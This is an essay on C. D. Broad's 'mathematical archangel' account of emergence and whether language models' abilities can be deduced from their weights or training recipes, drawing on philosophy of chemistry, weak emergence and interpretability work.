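# C. D. Broad's mathematical archangel and whether the abilities of language models are deducible

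## What Broad's archangel can and cannot deduce

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from huge amounts of text, to predict the next word. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) describes how each artificial neuron in such a network multiplies each incoming signal by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that its output fits the data better. The finished weights fix how the model responds. A model's scale depends on how many weights it has and how much text and computation went into its training. As developers scaled their models up, the models became able to write code and recall facts, although their main training consisted only of predicting text. Researchers call such abilities "emergent". According to *Large Language Models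 and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), they mostly mean that an ability missing from smaller models appears suddenly in larger ones. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1887–1971) had given the word a stricter definition a century earlier.

For Broad, a property of a whole is emergent when nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from how the parts behave alone or in other kinds of whole. The words "even in theory" matter because people can fail to deduce a property for reasons unrelated to the property itself, such as when the mathematics is too long or the parts are too small to see. To set those reasons aside, Broad (1925) imagined a "mathematical archangel", a reasoner with unlimited mathematical power, and asked what it still could not deduce. The archangel appears in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, the second chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*.

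### Three ways to explain a living thing

The chapter addresses an old dispute between mechanists and vitalists about life. A cat breathes, digests and has kittens, but the chemicals in it do none of this on their own. Broad thought the two sides had argued for years without distinguishing the positions open to them, and he distinguishes three between pages 55 and 60.

One position is that living things contain a special component that dead matter lacks. The German biologist Hans Driesch called it an entelechy and supposed that it directs the matter entering the body. Broad concedes that this has the same form as a good chemical explanation, such as that silver chloride differs from common salt because one contains silver and the other sodium. But chemists had isolated many elements, and they could move a group of atoms from one compound to another and watch the properties change. Nobody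 had isolated an entelechy, or passed one from a living man into a corpse and seen the corpse come to life. Broad found the theory unsatisfactory, though not impossible, and suspected that many people held it only because they disliked mechanism and had noticed no other option.

The other option was emergence. Emergentists and mechanists both do without a special component, and agree that a living body consists of ordinary materials and that its behaviour depends on how those materials fit together. Structure matters in chemistry too, since acetone and propionaldehyde contain carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in the same proportions but behave very differently. Mechanists think that someone who knew how the materials behave outside living bodies could, in theory, deduce how a living body behaves, while emergentists think the only way to find out is to study living bodies.

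Broad took the adjective "emergent" from Samuel Alexander and C. Lloyd Morgan, who had recently used it to describe how matter, life and mind appeared in turn. In *Emergent Evolution* (1923), Morgan traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. Mill's chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, in his *System of Logic* (1843), contrasts mechanics, where causes acting together produce the sum of their separate effects, with chemistry, where water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes Broad's version as the most developed in this British tradition.

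### The definition

On page 61 Broad puts the emergent theory in abstract terms. Take a whole that consists of constituents A, B and C in a relation R to each other, and write it R(A, B, C). For silver chloride the constituents would be silver and chlorine, and R would be the way they combine. An emergentist about this whole makes four claims:

1. Wholes of the form R(A, B, C) exist.
2. All wholes with constituents of the same kinds, in the same kind of relation, have certain characteristic properties.
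3. A, B and C can also occur in other wholes, where the relation is of a different kind.
4. Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties of R(A, B, C), even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes that are not of that form.

A mechanist accepts the first three claims and rejects only the fourth.

The fourth claim's mention of other wholes is important, as the example of weight shows. Morgan points out that a chemist could have calculated the weight of carbon bisulphide before anyone had made a molecule of it, by adding the weights of the carbon and sulphur that combine to form it. The chemist would also need the rule that weights add, but people learned that rule from other objects, and it holds for every kind of whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad* explains that mass and weight are therefore not emergent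 on Broad's definition.

Kim (2009), in *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible*, shows that "knowledge" in the definition can be replaced with "all the facts" about the constituents, including the laws that govern them. Whether a property is emergent therefore doesn't depend on whether anybody knows those facts.

### Two taps, a clock and silver chloride

Broad argues that explaining a whole by its parts always requires two separate pieces of information. The first is how the parts would behave on their own, and the second is the law of composition, the rule by which their behaviours combine when they act together. His simplest example is a pair of taps. If one tap running alone puts 10 litres a minute into a tank and another running alone puts in 15, the two together will not necessarily put in 25. If they draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. If one delivers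 hot water and the other cold, the volume changes on mixing, even though each tap runs as it did before.

Forces are a clearer case. If one force acting alone would give a body a velocity of 3 miles an hour to the east, and another would give it 4 miles an hour to the north, the two together give it a velocity of 5 miles an hour along a diagonal, because 3² + 4² = 5². Physicists found this rule, the vector sum, by experiment, and Broad sees no way to deduce it from the laws of the two forces taken separately. The vector sum is not even a sum in the everyday sense, since the velocity of 5 miles an hour does not contain the velocities of 3 and 4 as parts.

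So knowledge of the parts never suffices, even in mechanics. Broad writes on page 63 that where it seems to suffice, people are relying on a premise so familiar that they no longer notice it. They have found a law of composition by examining other wholes, and they assume that it will hold for the new one. This assumption is fairly safe in mechanics, because physicists have checked the law on wholes that differ greatly in make-up and complexity.

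On this assumption, a person who has never seen a clock can predict what it will do if they know how its springs, wheels and pendulum fit together and have learned the general rules about motion, springs and rigid bodies from other objects. Clocks are therefore Broad's standard example of a whole to which a mechanistic theory applies.

Silver chloride was different, as far as anyone knew in 1925. Studying silver alone and chlorine alone would reveal nothing about the compound, but that much is equally true of the taps. The important point, which Broad makes on page 64, is that studying other compounds would not help either. Chemists knew of no general law that would take them from the properties of any two elements to the properties of their compound. Nor did they have one law for silver compounds and another for chlorine compounds that they could put together to get silver chloride. They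 could learn the law for silver chloride only from samples of silver chloride, and they could extend it only to more samples of the same substance. (Broad grants that chemists had many partial laws. A certain grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen makes a compound acidic, for instance. But they had found those laws by comparing compounds, too.)

One might reply that combining with chlorine to form silver chloride is one of silver's properties, so anyone with complete knowledge of silver would already know about it. Broad accepts this description, on which the elements have "latent" properties that they show only in each other's presence. The alternative is to say that chemists know all the properties of the isolated elements but not the law by which those properties combine. He thinks the choice matters little, because either way nobody can predict the properties of an unexamined compound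 from the elements and their other compounds.

### Why Broad needed an archangel

The silver chloride example depends on the qualification "so far as we know", and chemists might have failed to find a general law merely because the problem was too hard for them. Broad addresses this possibility on pages 70 and 71, where he first supposes that the mechanist is right about chemistry. Every atom would then consist of charged particles that all obey the same elementary laws, and their actions would combine by a single law of composition, however complicated the whole. In theory, one could then deduce what an element combines with, in what proportions, and which of the compounds survive heating, without ever seeing a sample of the element. In practice, no chemist of the time could do this, so laboratory results would have looked much the same whether mechanism or emergence was true.

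Broad then removes two practical obstacles. The first is that the mathematics might be overwhelming even for someone who knew the structure and the laws. Broad calls this a trivial qualification for his purpose and removes it by replacing Ernest Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of the day, with a mathematical archangel. The second is that nobody can see the structure of an atom, so even a perfect mathematician would have to observe some samples and infer the structure from them. If mechanism were true, the mathematician could then deduce all the remaining properties without further observation. In the second version of the thought experiment, the archangel doesn't need the samples, because it can perceive the structure of atoms as easily as people perceive haystacks.

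Only the logical difference that Broad was after remains. If mechanism is true of chemistry, this second archangel can deduce the properties of silver chloride without having observed any. If emergence is true of chemistry, it is in the same position as a human chemist. It cannot predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed samples, and it cannot deduce the rest of the properties from a selection of them. Its mathematical power does not help, because it lacks a law of composition and could not calculate that law from what it already knows.

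Broad then argues that the archangel would have limits even in a world where chemistry is mechanistic. His example is ammonia. A chemistry book might report that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through a mixture of the two, that the resulting compound has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, and that it is a gas which dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell. The archangel could deduce all of this except the smell. It could predict what the gas would do to the lining of a human nose and to the nerves behind it. But it could not know that any smell would accompany those changes, let alone what ammonia smells like, unless someone told it or it had smelled ammonia itself.

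On page 80, Broad gives a further reason for thinking that the archangel could not deduce secondary qualities, which are smells, colours and other sensed qualities. A person can describe a motion that nobody has ever witnessed by specifying its direction and speed, but could not form the concept of sky-blue without having seen it, however long they reflected on colour in general or on other shades. Someone might therefore know that colours go with vibrations of a certain sort and still be unable to predict which shade goes with a particular vibration.

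Philosophers now call this line of thought the knowledge argument. Most discuss Frank Jackson's version, about a scientist who has all the physical information about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument, if sound, would show that experiences are distinct from processes in the nervous system, which someone who believes that the mind is a separate substance could also accept. Broad therefore needed other arguments for emergence, which he gives elsewhere in the book.

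### What Broad left open

Broad left open whether chemistry is emergent and whether the archangel would fail at it, though a reader of these pages could easily think he believed both. The sentence in which the archangel fails to predict silver chloride and the passage in which it succeeds with ammonia both begin with "if". On page 72 Broad writes that he sees no impossibility in a mechanistic chemistry or biology, and on page 73 he adds that he knows no reason why theoretically unpredictable behaviour should not appear at certain levels of complexity. He considered it very probable that atoms consist of charged particles in different arrangements, which is half of what a mechanist about chemistry needs. He left the rest to people who knew the evidence, which quantum mechanics was about to change.

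Broad is certain of emergence only for the secondary qualities, such as smells and colours. On pages 80 and 81 he contrasts these with breathing, a movement that one can describe without mentioning any colour or smell. Breathing may be emergent, in that nobody could deduce its details from any amount of knowledge about non-living things. But people can deduce the characteristic movements of a clock from what they know of other objects, so nobody can prove that breathing is any different. An apparently emergent law of physical behaviour may always turn out to reflect poor knowledge of microscopic structure, or poor mathematics. A claim that physical behaviour is emergent can therefore never be conclusively established, though producing the deduction would refute it. Broad thinks this doubt does not apply to smells and colours, because the archangel fails to predict them even with perfect mathematics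 and a full view of the structure.

### Fixed by the parts, yet not deducible

An emergent property still depends on the parts, as regularly as any other property does. On page 64 Broad writes that silver and chlorine "completely determined" the properties of silver chloride, meaning that whenever the two elements come together in the right proportions and relations, the result has those properties, and that nothing else has them. He extends the point to living bodies on pages 67 and 68: even if their behaviour is emergent, any whole composed of the same compounds in the same arrangement would be alive.

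Philosophers now say that such a property "supervenes" on its base, meaning that the same base always brings the same property with it. Kim takes the combination in his title, supervenient and yet not deducible, to be the core of Broad's concept, and he distinguishes it from the weaker idea, common among scientists, that a property is emergent if it surprises people or they cannot compute it. (He also suspects that the combination may turn out to be incoherent.)

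If the parts fix the property, something must connect the two. Broad thinks a law with no deeper explanation connects them, and he calls it a trans-ordinal law. On pages 77 to 79, he describes a world arranged in orders of complexity, with the things in each order composed of things from the order below. A trans-ordinal law links the properties of adjacent orders. For example, if the power to reproduce is emergent, then it is a trans-ordinal law that anything composed of certain chemical substances, in certain proportions and relations, has that power. Other features of living things might need no such law. Much about the heartbeat might follow from the physics and chemistry of non-living matter together with the structure of the body, and a living body has mass in the same way a stone does.

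Broad finds nothing mysterious or unscientific in laws of this kind. Once scientists have discovered one, they can use it like any other law to suggest experiments, make predictions and control things. It differs from other laws only in that scientists must wait for an actual instance of the higher order before they can discover it. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel could not have predicted the properties of the first sample of silver chloride, but any competent chemist who has studied that sample can predict the properties of the second.

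## Objections to the test, from chemistry to computer simulation

### Did quantum mechanics refute emergence in chemistry?

Broad published his book in 1925, just before physicists worked out quantum mechanics, the theory of how electrons and other very small particles behave. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used it to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond, starting from the electrical forces among two nuclei and two electrons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* recounts that the physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. If Dirac was right, the only remaining obstacle is mathematical difficulty, which Broad had called trivial, and an archangel could deduce the properties of silver chloride without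 a sample.

In *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, the most influential history of the movement, McLaughlin (1992) credits quantum mechanics with ending it. He argues that the doctrine was coherent but false. On this reading, emergentists were committed to "configurational forces", fundamental forces that only certain arrangements of particles can exert. Gravity and electromagnetism, by contrast, act between pairs of particles. Classical mechanics allows configurational forces, so a molecule or a living cell could have moved particles in ways that could not be predicted from any combination of pairwise forces. But physicists never found any configurational forces. Even the forces that seem to belong to whole molecules, such as the weak van der Waals attractions between them, are electromagnetic in origin.

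Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute the history. They found nobody in the literature of the period who treated quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and some people thought it helped the emergentist case. The entomologist W. M. Wheeler cited quantum theory in support of emergence at a congress in 1926, and Niels Bohr, one of the theory's founders, wrote in 1933 that biology had to take the existence of life as a starting point and could not explain it. Philosophers were hostile to emergentism from early on. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that an emergent property either depends on its base so completely that it adds nothing, or is independent enough to bring back dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate. The logical empiricists, who hoped to unify the sciences, disliked Samuel Alexander's advice to accept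 emergent qualities with "natural piety", which seemed to give up on explanation in advance. Interest in emergence revived in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism declined.

This is a good argument about the history, although some of the old criticisms were weak. Broad held that physicists had to discover the vector-sum rule by experiment, so several critics were wrong to complain that he thought people could know the laws of motion without experiment but not the laws of chemistry. Why philosophers abandoned emergentism also doesn't settle whether it was true, and Hilbert and Sartenaer do not contest McLaughlin's verdict that it was false.

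Some philosophers of chemistry do contest it, because they doubt that anyone has derived the structure of molecules from quantum mechanics. To describe a molecule, a physicist writes down its Hamiltonian, an expression for its total energy that covers the motion of every nucleus and electron and the attractions and repulsions among them. Isomers are compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements. For example, ethanol (the alcohol in wine) and dimethyl ether (a gas) both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The same particles give the same Hamiltonian, so the exact equation does not distinguish the two compounds. Broad's own examples, acetone and propionaldehyde, are also isomers.

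In *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, Scerri (2024) describes this as a long-standing problem. Chemists get round it with the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, which relies on nuclei being far heavier than electrons. They hold the nuclei still at chosen positions and solve the equation for the electrons alone. The philosopher Robin Hendry objects that chemists are assuming what they should explain, because they take the positions from what they already know about the molecule. He concludes that molecular structure is emergent. Scerri has been more cautious, and in 2012 advised waiting for further scientific results.

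Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert replied in 2020 that the problem is real but not specific to chemistry. Quantum mechanics often describes a system as in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, but anyone who measures the system finds only one of them. Physicists call this the measurement problem, and Franklin and Seifert argue that the puzzle about isomers is an instance of it. They consider three proposed solutions. Superpositions might collapse into a single state, each outcome might occur in a different branch of the world, or particles might always have definite positions that the usual description leaves out. Each solution would also explain why chemists find molecules with definite structures, without needing a law specific to chemistry. Hendry answers that it is still unclear what a superposition of two isomers would physically be.

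The isomer argument is a weaker objection to Broad's test than it looks. Broad lets the archangel know how the parts are arranged, so an archangel that can see atoms could tell which isomer it was looking at. It could also calculate the energy of every possible arrangement of the nuclei and find that ethanol and dimethyl ether are both stable. It might still be unable to explain why nuclei have definite positions at all. But that would be a single gap in physics, common to all molecules, while Broad's emergent chemistry would need a separate law just for silver chloride.

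### Which properties of the parts count

The result of the test also depends on what the archangel is allowed to know at the start. An archangel that knew every property of hydrogen would already know that it forms a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. It could then "deduce" the transparency of water by looking it up, and nothing would be emergent. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, credit this objection to Kurt Grelling. At the other extreme, almost everything would be emergent if the archangel knew only how each part behaves in isolation. It could not even work out the weight of a pile of sand, because it would have no evidence that weights add.

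Broad's definition blocks the trivial deduction because it lets the archangel use only what silver does alone and in other kinds of whole. Silver's power to form silver chloride appears only when silver chloride forms, so the archangel may not use that power even if, as Broad allows on pages 65 and 66, it counts as one of silver's properties.

Hempel and Oppenheim agree that the test needs some such restriction, but they think it makes emergence relative. They define a property of a whole as emergent relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts and a list of attributes of those parts. The property is emergent if nobody could deduce it from those attributes using that theory. For example, the volume of a brick wall follows by addition from the volumes of its bricks, but not from the volumes of its molecules. The voltage of a set of batteries does not follow from the voltages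 of the individual batteries unless the list also includes how they are connected. A chemist who knows that a molecule of sarcolactic acid contains a carbon atom attached to four different groups can predict that a solution of the acid rotates the plane of polarised light, but only with a theory that links such atoms to rotation. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that emergence reflects "the scope of our knowledge at a given time". Ernest Nagel reached a similar conclusion in *The Structure of Science* (1961).

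Critics also have a counterexample to Broad. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used regularities among the known elements to predict a new one, along with several properties of the element and its compounds. Chemists discovered the element, germanium, in 1886. Broad wrote that it would be useless to compare compounds in the hope of finding a general law for predicting new ones, and Mendeleev's success suggests that this was too strong. On Broad's own definition, a property that chemists can predict from other compounds is not emergent, so at least some properties of germanium's compounds were not emergent.

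The objection that emergence is relative to current theories is weaker. Kim notes that Broad and Morgan meant emergence to be an objective feature of the world, and the archangel allows Broad to treat it as one. Broad asks what follows from complete knowledge of the parts outside the whole in question, including every law they obey there. The result doesn't change as theories improve, as it would under Hempel and Oppenheim's test, which uses only the theories available at a given time. It still depends on what counts as a part and which other wholes the archangel may study.

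Boogerd, Bruggeman and colleagues (2005), in *Emergence and Its Place in Nature*, try to settle which other wholes the archangel may study. If it may study more complex wholes, it can pick one that contains the whole in question, and the deduction is trivial again. Equally complex wholes raise the same problem, since some will be nearly identical to the one in question. Boogerd and colleagues therefore allow only simpler wholes. Broad wavered on this, since on page 59 he mentions "wholes of a simpler kind" but also lets a chemist use silver chloride as evidence about common salt, although the two are equally complex.

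Boogerd and colleagues also distinguish two ways the archangel could fail. A property meets their "vertical" condition if nobody could explain it even from how the parts behave inside the whole. Smells meet this condition if Broad is right about them. A property meets the "horizontal" condition if nobody could deduce how the parts behave inside the whole from how those parts behave in simpler wholes. Boogerd and colleagues argue that living cells have horizontally emergent properties, even though everything in a cell has a mechanistic explanation.

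Their example is a chain of three enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Enzyme 1 makes a chemical X₁ from a constant supply, enzyme 2 turns X₁ into X₂, and enzyme 3 turns X₂ into an end product. Suppose that an experimenter holds X₂ constant, disturbs X₁ slightly and sees it return to its old level. Suppose also that X₂ recovers in the same way when the experimenter holds X₁ constant. One might expect the full chain to be stable too, but it may not be. If x₁ and x₂ are small disturbances to the two chemicals, they change at these rates:

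dx₁/dt = ax₁ + bx₂

dx₂/dt = cx₁ + dx₂

The numbers a and d describe how each chemical affects its own rate of change, while b and c describe how each affects the other's. Each chemical recovers on its own if a and d are negative, but the full chain is stable only if ad is also greater than bc. For example, if a and d are both −1, b is 2 and c is 1, then ad is 1 and bc is 2, so the chain is unstable. A small rise in X₁ raises X₂, which raises X₁ faster than X₁ can recover.

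The problem with this example is that an archangel would have everything the calculation uses. Boogerd and colleagues acknowledge that biochemists can measure in a test tube how each enzyme's rate depends on the chemicals it interacts with. They reply that an enzyme's behaviour in the chain depends on the state of the whole chain. It does, but that state follows from the same rate laws, together with the starting concentrations and the surroundings. An archangel that knew the rate laws would therefore deduce the instability, even though someone who had watched only the two halves of the chain would miss it.

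Malaterre (2009), in *Are self-organizing biochemical networks emergent?*, makes a related criticism about random Boolean networks rather than the enzyme example. These networks are simple models of gene regulation in which each gene is on or off and switches according to the states of a few others. At a critical number of connections per gene, a network's behaviour changes from orderly to disorderly. People had called this number "emergent" or "irreducible", but Malaterre argues that network theory explains it mathematically, and that this weakens the case for emergence in real biochemical networks.

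### The smell of ammonia

Better physics and biochemistry would not help the archangel predict the smell of ammonia. Broad's conclusion concerned only the law that links ammonia's structure to its smell, but Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) uses the same kind of case to argue that physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, is false. When Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, comes out and sees red, she seems to learn a new fact, what seeing red is like. If she already knew all the physical facts, this must be a fact of another kind.

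Many physicalists accept that Mary and the archangel would learn something, but deny that it would be a non-physical fact. In Brian Loar's version of this reply, Mary gains a new concept of a property she already knew about. Someone who knows that Mark Twain wrote a certain novel may be surprised to hear that Samuel Clemens wrote it, although there is only one author. In the same way, "this smell" and "this activity in the nervous system" might refer to one property. People can acquire the first concept only by having the experience, so chemistry cannot supply it. A physicalist can therefore agree with Broad's remarks about the concept of sky-blue, and add that the archangel is missing a concept rather than a fact.

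A defender of Broad can answer that the comparison with names is imperfect. An archangel with full information about Twain's life could work out that the two names belong to one man. It could also deduce that water is transparent, because being transparent just means letting light through, and it can calculate whether water does that. But as Boogerd and colleagues explain, when we call something red or say that it smells of ammonia, we are not saying that its parts move in a certain way. So a physicalist who gives Loar's reply has to accept an identity between smells and nervous activity that nobody could deduce from the physical facts. Jackson eventually sided with the physicalists, but philosophers still disagree about the argument.

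### Whether simulating counts as deducing

Many of the properties that scientists now call emergent are deducible in principle and merely laborious to work out. Mark Bedau defined this kind of emergence in *Weak Emergence* (1997) for systems whose smallest parts change according to a rule, which he calls the microdynamic. A large-scale state of such a system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, which means starting from the system's initial state and applying the rule repeatedly. A solar eclipse is not weakly emergent, as Bedau and Humphreys (2008) point out in the introduction to their anthology *Emergence*, because celestial mechanics lets astronomers predict one without simulation.

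The standard examples come from cellular automata, grids of cells that all follow one simple rule. In John Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, shifted one cell along a diagonal. Another five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and sends out six gliders along the way. Nobody knows how to work out these numbers from the starting pattern without running the rule, which is how people found them.

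Running the rule is a form of deduction, though one might object that it is just a way of observing the whole, like studying a sample of silver chloride. A simulation needs only the rule for a single cell and the starting pattern, and each step follows logically from the one before. A record of all 1,103 steps would therefore be a proof, and the archangel could follow a proof of any length. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually die out. But the rule and the starting pattern still fix the answer, so the difficulty is purely mathematical, and Broad invented the archangel to set such difficulties aside.

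Weakly emergent properties are therefore not emergent in Broad's sense, which is closer to what David Chalmers calls strong emergence in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006). For Chalmers, a phenomenon is strongly emergent when it arises from a lower level but truths about it are not deducible, even in principle, from truths about that level. It is weakly emergent when truths about it are merely unexpected, given the principles that govern the lower level. A phenomenon that arises from a lower level is thus strongly emergent if the archangel cannot deduce it, and at most weakly emergent otherwise. This assumes that "truths about the lower level" leave out what the parts do only inside the whole. Otherwise even an emergent chemistry would be deducible, because those truths would already include how the particles in silver chloride move. Chalmers thinks that consciousness is the one clear case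 of strong emergence, while Bedau sees no evidence for any.

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, base their doubts about strong emergence on physics. Physicists have a very accurate theory of how electrons and other particles behave, and it also makes predictions about the particles in a brain. Carroll and Parola argue that those predictions would have to be wrong if consciousness were strongly emergent. This is a powerful objection to configurational forces, which would change how particles move. It is weaker against Broad's claim about ammonia, because his archangel correctly predicts every movement in the nose and nerves and misses only the smell.

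The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead counts emergence as weak if it is compatible with physicalism and strong if it is not. Physicalists who reply to Jackson in Loar's way hold that the smell of ammonia is physical even though the archangel could not deduce it. On their view, the smell is strongly emergent by Chalmers's definition but at most weakly emergent by the encyclopedia's.

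## What can be deduced from a model's weights or training recipe

Broad's test can be applied to a language model by treating the artificial neurons (units) as the parts and the wiring between them, including the weight on each connection, as the arrangement. Nobody seems to have applied the archangel to language models in print, so the implications drawn here are a reconstruction from Broad's definition.

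### From the weights to the outputs

Suppose the archangel has a finished model's weights and its architecture, the plan of which units feed into which. Programmers wrote the law of composition for these units, so the archangel has that law, though it might lack one in chemistry. Units combine their weighted signals by the same rule in every network of the same design, so the archangel could learn the rule from other networks and apply it to a new one, as with Broad's clock.

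A network of three units is enough to show this. It has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and a unit "fires" when it sends a 1 instead of a 0:

- Unit h₁ fires if x + y ≥ 1.
- Unit h₂ fires if x + y ≥ 2.
- The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ ≥ 1.

When both inputs are off, no unit fires. When one is on, h₁ fires and h₂ does not, so the output unit fires. When both are on, h₁ and h₂ both fire and their difference is 0, so the output unit does not fire. The network therefore detects whether exactly one input is on.

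No single unit of this kind could do that. Such a unit fires when ax + by ≥ t, for some weights a and b and threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t must be above 0. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b must each be at least t. But then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. The network therefore has an ability that none of its units could have under any choice of weights. The ability is still not emergent in Broad's sense, because it follows from the rule for a single unit and the wiring, and the archangel could know both without having seen this network run.

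A language model computes its outputs in the same way, but with far more weights and a more complicated rule. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers that stand for each token by mixing in information from other relevant tokens. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, often by a random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The archangel can deduce the probabilities from the weights, and it can also deduce the exact text if it knows the random numbers.

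Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) argue in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* that any fixed language model is equivalent to a finite-state transducer, a machine with a finite number of internal states and a fixed table that gives its output and next state for each symbol it reads. The table may be very large, but its size makes no difference to the archangel. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that reads 1,000 tokens at a time has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full-length inputs.

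The archangel does need to know how the computer rounds. If a machine rounds to a whole number after every addition, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right and 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. Real computers round much more finely, but the order of addition can still change the result slightly.

### From the recipe to the weights

Broad lets the archangel see the structure of the whole. In a harder version of the test, the archangel gets only the recipe, not the finished weights. The recipe consists of the starting weights, the training text and its order, the rule for adjusting weights, and the details of the arithmetic. This version is closer to the ammonia example, where the archangel also had to deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine.

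At each step of training, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on some of the text, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The archangel can do all of these calculations, arrive at the finished weights and deduce the outputs as before. Nobody knows a general way to skip the steps. If there is none, a model's abilities are weakly emergent relative to the recipe, in Bedau's sense, like the later stages of a pattern in the Game of Life. The recipe also has to be complete. If it called for random starting weights without giving their values, the archangel could deduce how probable each finished model was, but not which one the developers would get.

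For human beings, tiny errors would ruin the calculation. Havlík cites experiments from 2021 in which Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. He compares this with the weather, where small differences also grow quickly. If an error doubled at every step, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ would exceed 1 after 34 steps. The archangel avoids the problem because it starts with no error. Such sensitivity makes forecasting much harder, but the recipe can still fix the result exactly.

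Training recipes differ greatly in length. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games without any training data. A short program and a random seed (the number that fixes all the "random" choices) in principle determine everything about it. A language model's recipe also includes its training text, which may run to trillions of words. Krakauer and colleagues call systems like this "knowledge-in" because their complexity comes largely from outside, whereas a crystal gets its structure from simple interactions among simple parts. Some abilities therefore look less surprising to anyone who has read the recipe. Millière and Buckner point out that a model's plausible chess moves are not very mysterious if its training text contained thousands of chess games.

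### Havlík's case that abilities are not deducible

Havlík appears to disagree with all this. He writes that there is no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce how a network generalises from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. His main reason is that abilities belong to the whole network. The ability to recognise cats, for example, is spread across a network's weights, and no single neuron or layer has it. He adds that nobody can deduce what individual neurons do from what the model can do, either.

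What this shows depends on whether a description of the neurons includes their connections. If it doesn't, Havlík is right, but the same is true of the three-unit network. Suppose its output unit fired when h₂ − h₁ ≥ 1 instead. The two hidden units would behave as before, but the output unit would never fire, because h₂ never fires without h₁. A description of h₁ and h₂ alone would therefore not distinguish the two networks. But predicting how a clock runs also requires knowing how its gears fit together, and Broad always lets the archangel know how the parts are arranged.

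If the description includes the connections, the claim is much harder to defend. The model's output is the activity of its last layer, which follows from the layer before it, and so on back to the input. Havlík accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic. Determinism alone would not make its output deducible, since Broad thought silver and chlorine completely determined the properties of silver chloride, even though those properties could not be deduced from them. But the rule connecting a network's parts to its output is already known and holds across networks.

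On the most charitable reading, Havlík means there is no shortcut. He often says there is no "analytical" way to get from neurons to abilities, and he compares neural networks with cellular automata and Bedau's weak emergence, suggesting that a similar principle might apply to training. This may well be true, but it is weaker than saying the abilities can't be deduced, since the archangel can run the simulation.

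Havlík's two supporting arguments don't close the gap. The failure of the reverse deduction shows only that different weights can produce the same behaviour, and Broad never required that anyone be able to infer the parts from the whole. Havlík also appeals to physics, where philosophers dispute whether the laws of heat follow from the behaviour of molecules, because the derivations seem to need some quantities that come only from experiment. But a neural network has no such missing quantities, since every weight is stored in a file.

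### Emergence as a shorter description

For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires a compressed, higher-level description that predicts what the system will do while ignoring most of the detail. They also reject the common usage, on which an ability is emergent because it is sudden or surprising. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which predicts how a liquid flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking individual molecules. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights.

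Their best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete, because another study described this supposed representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and because they see only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

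Krakauer and colleagues use "emergence" in a different sense from Broad. An archangel could deduce the flow of a liquid from its molecules, so the flow is not emergent for Broad, but it is a standard example of emergence for Krakauer and colleagues. A language model's abilities could also be emergent in their sense, even though the archangel can deduce them from the weights. People, unlike the archangel, need a shorter description than the weights, and one way to find out whether they have a good one is to try to prove something with it.

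### Attempts at actual deduction

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 151 very small transformers. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights, and its task was to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. Running a model on all 17 million or so possible inputs proves its accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetical operations. That proof would be enough for the archangel, but the method quickly becomes impractical for larger models.

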